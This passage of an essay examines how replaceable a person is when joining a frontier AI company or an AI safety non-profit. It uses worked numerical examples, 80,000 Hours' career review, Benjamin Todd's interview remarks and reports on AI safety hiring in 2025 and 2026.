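But Eli came close to getting a job at one frontier company, so he has a good chance of getting one at another. If he joins a rival and does 8 units of harm there, Dana's decision adds 10 − 8 + 8 = 10 units, the same as if nobody could have replaced her. If the rival is more reckless and his work there does 12 units of harm, the total is 14. Dana's replaceability factor is then 140%, which means her decision to join does more harm than her own work does.

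As Todd argued in his thesis, the chain may go on. Perhaps Eli displaces Farah, who would have done 6 units of harm at the rival and now leaves the industry, so the original sum of 10 falls to 4. Or perhaps Eli was the rare applicant who, if turned down, would take up AI safety research and prevent 5 units of harm. Dana's joining then changes total harm by 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, making the world slightly safer.

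Dana can't know which of these is true, but she can make a reasonable guess, because most people who nearly get a job training larger models probably want to do that work. As long as several companies are short of such people, the first or second version is more likely than the last. The effect of her joining also depends on what she would do otherwise. If she would do the same work for a rival, her choice hardly affects the industry, but if she would work on safety, the world also loses whatever she would have achieved there.

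### Safety roles and roles that speed up AI

Not everyone at these companies does the work that Dana would do. In its review, 80,000 Hours identifies some roles that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk: research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), some work on governance, policies for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. It thinks a few of these are among the highest-impact jobs anywhere. But it expects the vast majority of jobs, including those in marketing, HR and sales, mainly to help the company succeed and to bring powerful AI sooner. It recommends avoiding those jobs unless you trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping the company.

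A safety researcher should hope to be hard to replace, but an engineer whose work does direct harm should hope to be easy to replace, because being replaceable reduces both the good and the harm a person's work adds. With a factor of 0.9, a safety researcher who directly does 20 units of good has a counterfactual impact of +18, and an engineer who directly does 20 units of harm has one of −18. If the factor falls to 0.1, these become +2 and −2.

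It would be convenient to believe that one is indispensable on an AI company's safety team but easy to replace in any other role there, and there is some reason to believe it. Safety roles need people who understand both the risks and the technology, and 80,000 Hours says these roles can be very hard to fill. In 2020 Todd told Koehler and colleagues that companies couldn't solve this just by spending more, because people who care deeply about making AI safe choose better research topics than people who just find the subject interesting. Far more people can write good training code. But the evidence of fast hiring and scarce talent covers engineers too, so anyone who holds both beliefs should be able to explain the difference.

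Replaceability alone also can't turn a net harmful job into a good one, because multiplying a negative number by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it positive. At most, it can reduce the net harm to zero. For the job to do net good, the person would have to provide a benefit that a replacement wouldn't, such as MacAskill's donations, or do the job differently than the replacement would have.

Career capital is the benefit of working at AI companies that people mention most often. An anonymous expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes in the review noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would therefore add only 1/6,000 to work on AI capabilities, while the safety field might gain a future leader. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't say it is always wrong. The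 expert's point is about neglectedness. Todd estimates that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, so the proportional increase from one more person is at least 50 times larger there than in capabilities. This is a good argument for going into safety, but it supports working on capabilities first only if you later move to safety and couldn't have learned the same things elsewhere.

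Many jobs don't fit into either group. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to control models. It also made them much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It also reports that some companies have encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles.

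### Todd's view in May 2026

When asked in The Cognitive Revolution interview whether people should join frontier companies, Todd said "it's complicated". He never mentioned replaceability. Labenz brought up the reasoning that somebody is going to do this, "so I guess it should be me", which he saw in both companies and individuals. But he asked how people can tell whether they would stay true to their values under pressure, and Todd answered that question.

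Todd thought that frontier companies were among the best places for technical research on alignment and control (keeping an AI from doing damage even if it isn't aligned). They have some of the strongest teams, and their researchers can get ideas put into the product, which may be necessary for the ideas to help much. He also cited Redwood Research, an independent group that helped pioneer control research, as proof that people can do this work outside the companies. The main argument against joining was that it might speed up AI and bring the risks sooner. He left each person to judge how much that matters.

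Todd traced much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it is very likely and that alignment research has no real hope see an indefinite pause as the only option, so they consider working at an AI company useless or harmful. Those who think AI is coming regardless, and that humanity will probably get through, are keener to join a company and improve the odds. Todd wouldn't entirely rule out joining a more safety-minded company to help it win. This applies the replaceability argument to a whole company and faces the same objection, that if rivals speed up in response, the company has added to the race as well as taking another company's place in it.

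Todd was more positive about having a few worried people inside even a reckless company. The first precautions are the easiest, so a handful of staff might make things much safer, even if they achieved far less than they should. They could also raise the alarm if something got out of hand. Ideally, he wanted a few of these people at every leading company. Although he didn't use the term, their replaceability is low, because without them probably nobody would take those first steps. But he doubted that many people could do this, because most who disagree with their employer's mission last only a couple of years. He said that almost everyone especially concerned about safety had left OpenAI.

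He was also suspicious of how convenient it is to conclude that your most impactful option is a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wanted anyone who reached that conclusion to question their motives and to have a concrete plan that they couldn't carry out just as well elsewhere. He thought they should judge a company by its hard decisions and whether it kept its commitments, rather than by its "good vibes". Because standards slip gradually, they should also find friends who will call them out, and perhaps give those friends a written commitment about what they will do if certain things happen. People grow more like their colleagues, so he thought it better to choose a company with the right culture at the start than to count on resisting a bad influence later.

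*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) shows how hard it is to deal with financial incentives, even for someone who has thought about them. Joe Carlsmith had spent years researching risks from AI at a large foundation before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his shares lose value, but recognised that his incentives might still distort his judgement. In the comments, one reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe.

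### The case against joining in any role

Some people in AI safety think that nobody who fears a catastrophe should work for these companies, even on safety. Their best argument is that no company knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and all of them are trying to build one anyway. An extra safety researcher is unlikely to solve that problem in time. The researcher's work also makes the models more useful and easier to sell, and gives the company grounds to tell governments and itself that it is safe to continue. If so, the direct effect of a safety role is negative too, and being hard to replace in one makes a person's impact worse.

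Todd accepted part of this when Labenz put a version of it to him. He said that safety research does sometimes make AI more capable, and that the question is whether the benefits make up for it. He found the present less scary than a world in which AI advances nearly as fast but nobody studies how to make it safe. Because he is very uncertain about what will happen, he wants some people to build support for an international pause, perhaps for a year, when AI becomes able to speed up its own development. He wants others to prepare in case no pause comes, because relying entirely on a pause would leave easy improvements undone.

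Todd conceded that safety research makes no sense if alignment and control are impossible, so critics who are confident of that have no reason to change their minds. For everyone else, the portfolio is a reasonable answer as long as its parts don't interfere with each other. Critics think they do, because a company with a respected safety team looks more responsible, which may make governments less willing to impose a pause. Todd didn't say how large he thought that effect was.

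## Jobs at AI safety organisations and the fear of displacing someone equally good

Suppose an AI safety non-profit offers Mira a research job. Hundreds of people applied, and the runner-up, Noah, is about as able as she is and worries about the same risks. If she says no, Noah will do the work. This thought makes a useful job look pointless, just as it can make a harmful job at an AI company look harmless. Todd feared in 2015 that it had led people to turn down useful jobs at non-profits.

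Shared aims make the worry worse than it is for someone earning to give, because Noah would use the job just as Mira would.

### Two effects that offset each other

In the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd answered that replacement and spillovers partly offset each other. Either no other candidate is as good as Mira and the non-profit needs her, or hiring her frees Noah to do something else about the same problem. Todd found this intuitive, because more gets done when more talented people want to work on a problem. If replacement always cancelled out what people did, nobody could achieve anything.

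*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces what happens after you displace someone. In its example, if you take a software job at Charity A, the runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That person goes to Charity C in place of someone who wasn't really qualified. All three charities get a better developer, even if you were only slightly better than the runner-up. In a comment, though, the post's author wrote that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. That is true only if the other person then finds nothing useful to do.

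### If there are only a hundred good jobs

Koehler objected that the displaced person may find nothing useful to do, as when Mira takes the last of the world's hundred great openings and leaves none for Noah. Koehler thought this was more than a thought experiment, because organisations in 2020 were struggling to absorb new people. Todd conceded that Mira would then be more replaceable, and that Noah's fallback would be earning to give, which might only mean taking a moderately paid job and donating 10%.

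Suppose Mira is worth $300,000 more to the non-profit than an empty post, and $100,000 more than Noah. If Noah fills a post that would otherwise stay empty and is just as valuable there, Mira adds the full $300,000. If he leaves the field and donates $20,000 over the same period, she adds $120,000, or 40% as much.

Todd thought that people like Noah had more options than Koehler's example allowed. They could join a government department, a university or a foundation, and direct some of its existing budget to a problem that nobody else there would have worked on. But he admitted that this takes more independence, since each of them may be the only person there who cares about the problem.

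There also seems to be more useful work to do in AI safety than there was in 2020. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, many with clear goals, and said there was probably a way to help whatever your skills are. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic, is married to its president and has a large financial stake in it.) But these projects aren't job vacancies, so Noah still needs somebody to pay him and, if he is new to the field, somebody to supervise him.

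### Why money didn't buy enough people

In 2020 Todd described AI safety research as having plenty of money but too few skilled people. DeepMind, OpenAI and some non-profits had funds to hire, and anyone who met their standard could usually get a job. Under this kind of hiring, called threshold hiring, a good applicant displaces nobody.

Funding had grown faster than the number of people available to do the work. Around 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding this kind of work on a large scale, with billions of dollars available. Todd guessed that the number of people committed to effective altruism was growing by about 30% a year, which roughly triples it in four years. By 2020 he thought the gap between funding and people had narrowed but not closed.

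Todd thought higher salaries helped less than people expect. You can't quickly make someone care about AI risk by paying them more, and the people who care most about doing good tend to care least about pay. A non-profit also can't easily pay a newcomer three times as much as everyone else without raising other salaries too, and universities often have fixed pay scales. Fellowships can bring in motivated people, but they take time. Koehler suggested that with enough time, money could buy almost any mix of skills. Todd agreed that these shortages matter more when time is short, so they matter most to people who expect powerful AI soon.

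### A hundred strong applicants and five hires

Todd's main example was Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the foundation's aims. After three work tests and an interview, the foundation gave 12 people a three-month trial. It hired four of them, plus one person who had done so well on the tests that they skipped the trial.

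Todd disagreed with readers who concluded that Open Philanthropy had all the talent it needed and that its staff were replaceable. The foundation had billions of dollars, so it could easily have paid for a sixth analyst if it had found one who was ready to start. And you can't tell from a large number of applicants how much better the fifth person was than the sixth.

Muehlhauser criticised Open Philanthropy more than Todd did. He thought the applicant pool was strong and that Open Philanthropy was weak at assessing people and putting them to work. It usually took about two months of the trial to judge whether someone was a good fit. Much of the work was new, so there were few training materials and no finished examples to copy. He suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy rejected could excel there later.

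So the round is good evidence that an employer can reject many able people and still be short of staff, but weak evidence that those people were much worse than the ones it hired. If an employer is short of capacity to train people, Mira's replaceability depends on how much training she needs. If she needs a lot, she takes a place that Noah could have had, much as in Koehler's example. If she can start work with little help, the employer may have room for both.

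### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, found a similar problem across the field when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with the money to grow were turning away promising people and hiring those who needed almost no supervision. AI tools were raising hiring standards further, because beginners often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. These are interviewees' impressions, not measurements, but BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports that employers most want people who can "hit the ground running".

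AI safety organisations attract many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on 25 interviews, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. Applicants who look qualified also aren't always good at the job. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the jobseekers interviewed came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so the sample may overrepresent frustrated jobseekers.

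Those long vacancies matter for replaceability because, if the non-profit would leave the post empty rather than hire Noah, Mira displaces nobody, no matter how many people applied.

Todd still thought in May 2026 that important organisations lacked staff. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of METR, which measures what AI models can do. It had about 20 projects it wanted to do but only enough engineers for two or three. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he said operations, communications and policy were also short of people.

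### "We already have enough staff"

Critics find this hard to reconcile with applicants' experience. In the February 2026 forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why organisations with money, urgent problems and hundreds of excellent applicants don't create more jobs. Technology companies that badly needed staff during the pandemic hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. To Nick, AI safety employers look more like ordinary businesses that already have enough people.

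Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that people with great credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. Nick answered that organisations should then spend their money on managers and training. That seems right, so "we need more people" can mislead most recent graduates even if it is true of experienced managers.

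Another commenter, Anaeli V., thought selection was so unreliable that employers would do about as well with a tenth of the applicants. If so, an offer is weaker evidence than Todd assumed that Mira is better than Noah. The two could still perform very differently in the job, even if the employer can't tell them apart and chooses almost at random.

Todd had himself warned in 2020 that effective altruism's non-profits didn't have enough jobs for everyone who wanted one, including about 76% of the movement's most engaged people. Even if a shortage of skills tripled an acceptance rate from 2% to 6%, he pointed out, most applicants would still be rejected. He advised people to apply if in doubt, since applications take months and a job can last for years, but to have a less competitive backup.

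### Joining, founding or training first

By May 2026, Todd thought a really good new organisation could raise a lot of money quickly. More funders had entered the field, and Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their shares, which he thought could come to tens of billions of dollars over time. He still thought extra donations were useful.

He saw room both to start organisations and to join existing ones. He thought entrepreneurial people lean too far towards founding, because creating something from nothing is satisfying, while the effect of making somebody else's organisation 5% better is hard to feel. If that organisation is already achieving a great deal, the 5% may be worth more than a new organisation. But he thought founders can sometimes find a funder who wants something done and simply do it, and that this works better among non-profits than in business, where most obvious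 gaps have already been filled.

Todd didn't connect this advice to replaceability, but it is relevant to Koehler's objection. A founder who fills a gap that nobody else would have filled displaces no one and creates jobs for people like Noah. The gain is smaller if the new organisation takes its senior staff from an existing one, because the field then has no more supervisors than before.

Someone who can't yet do much without supervision might do better to train first. Todd thought everyone should plan over at least five or ten years, even if they expect AI to advance quickly. The length of the plan should depend on when a person can do the most good, which for people working on AI may include the years after it overtakes humans. He estimated that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years, so it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon.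 That is slightly too generous, because a year of training followed by four years at 120% produces only 4.8 years of work. But a 25% gain would make up the full five years, and he thought many people could gain more than 20%.

Training looks even better for someone who is easy to replace, because another person does the job in the meantime. Suppose Mira would produce 10 units of good a year in a job, and Noah, who would otherwise do nothing useful, would produce 5 in her place. If she does the job for five years, she adds 25 units. If she trains for a year and then produces 12 units a year for four years, she adds 28, assuming she can still get the job.

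### What would the employer do without you?

Mira can apply before settling any of this, because she displaces nobody until she accepts an offer. Todd told Qureshi that people should contact organisations early to ask how their skills might help and what they could do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role.

Once she has an offer, the most useful step is still to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as Todd recommended in 2015. It might hire Noah, advertise again or leave the post empty. She can also ask how much more supervision Noah would need, and whether the employer would hire both of them if it could. If it would, and it has the money and managers to do so, she isn't taking his place.

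An employer that wants a candidate to accept has a reason to flatter her, and Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that the employer may not know how good she or the runner-up is. So she should give less weight to praise than to facts such as how long the post has been open and whether the last search ended without a hire.

If the employer would happily hire Noah tomorrow, Mira needs to know what he would do instead. Employers sometimes have some idea of this, and Open Philanthropy offered to connect its strongest unsuccessful applicants with other organisations. Mira knows her own alternatives much better than Noah's. If she has another offer where she would do nearly as much good and he has nothing comparable, she should probably let him have the job.
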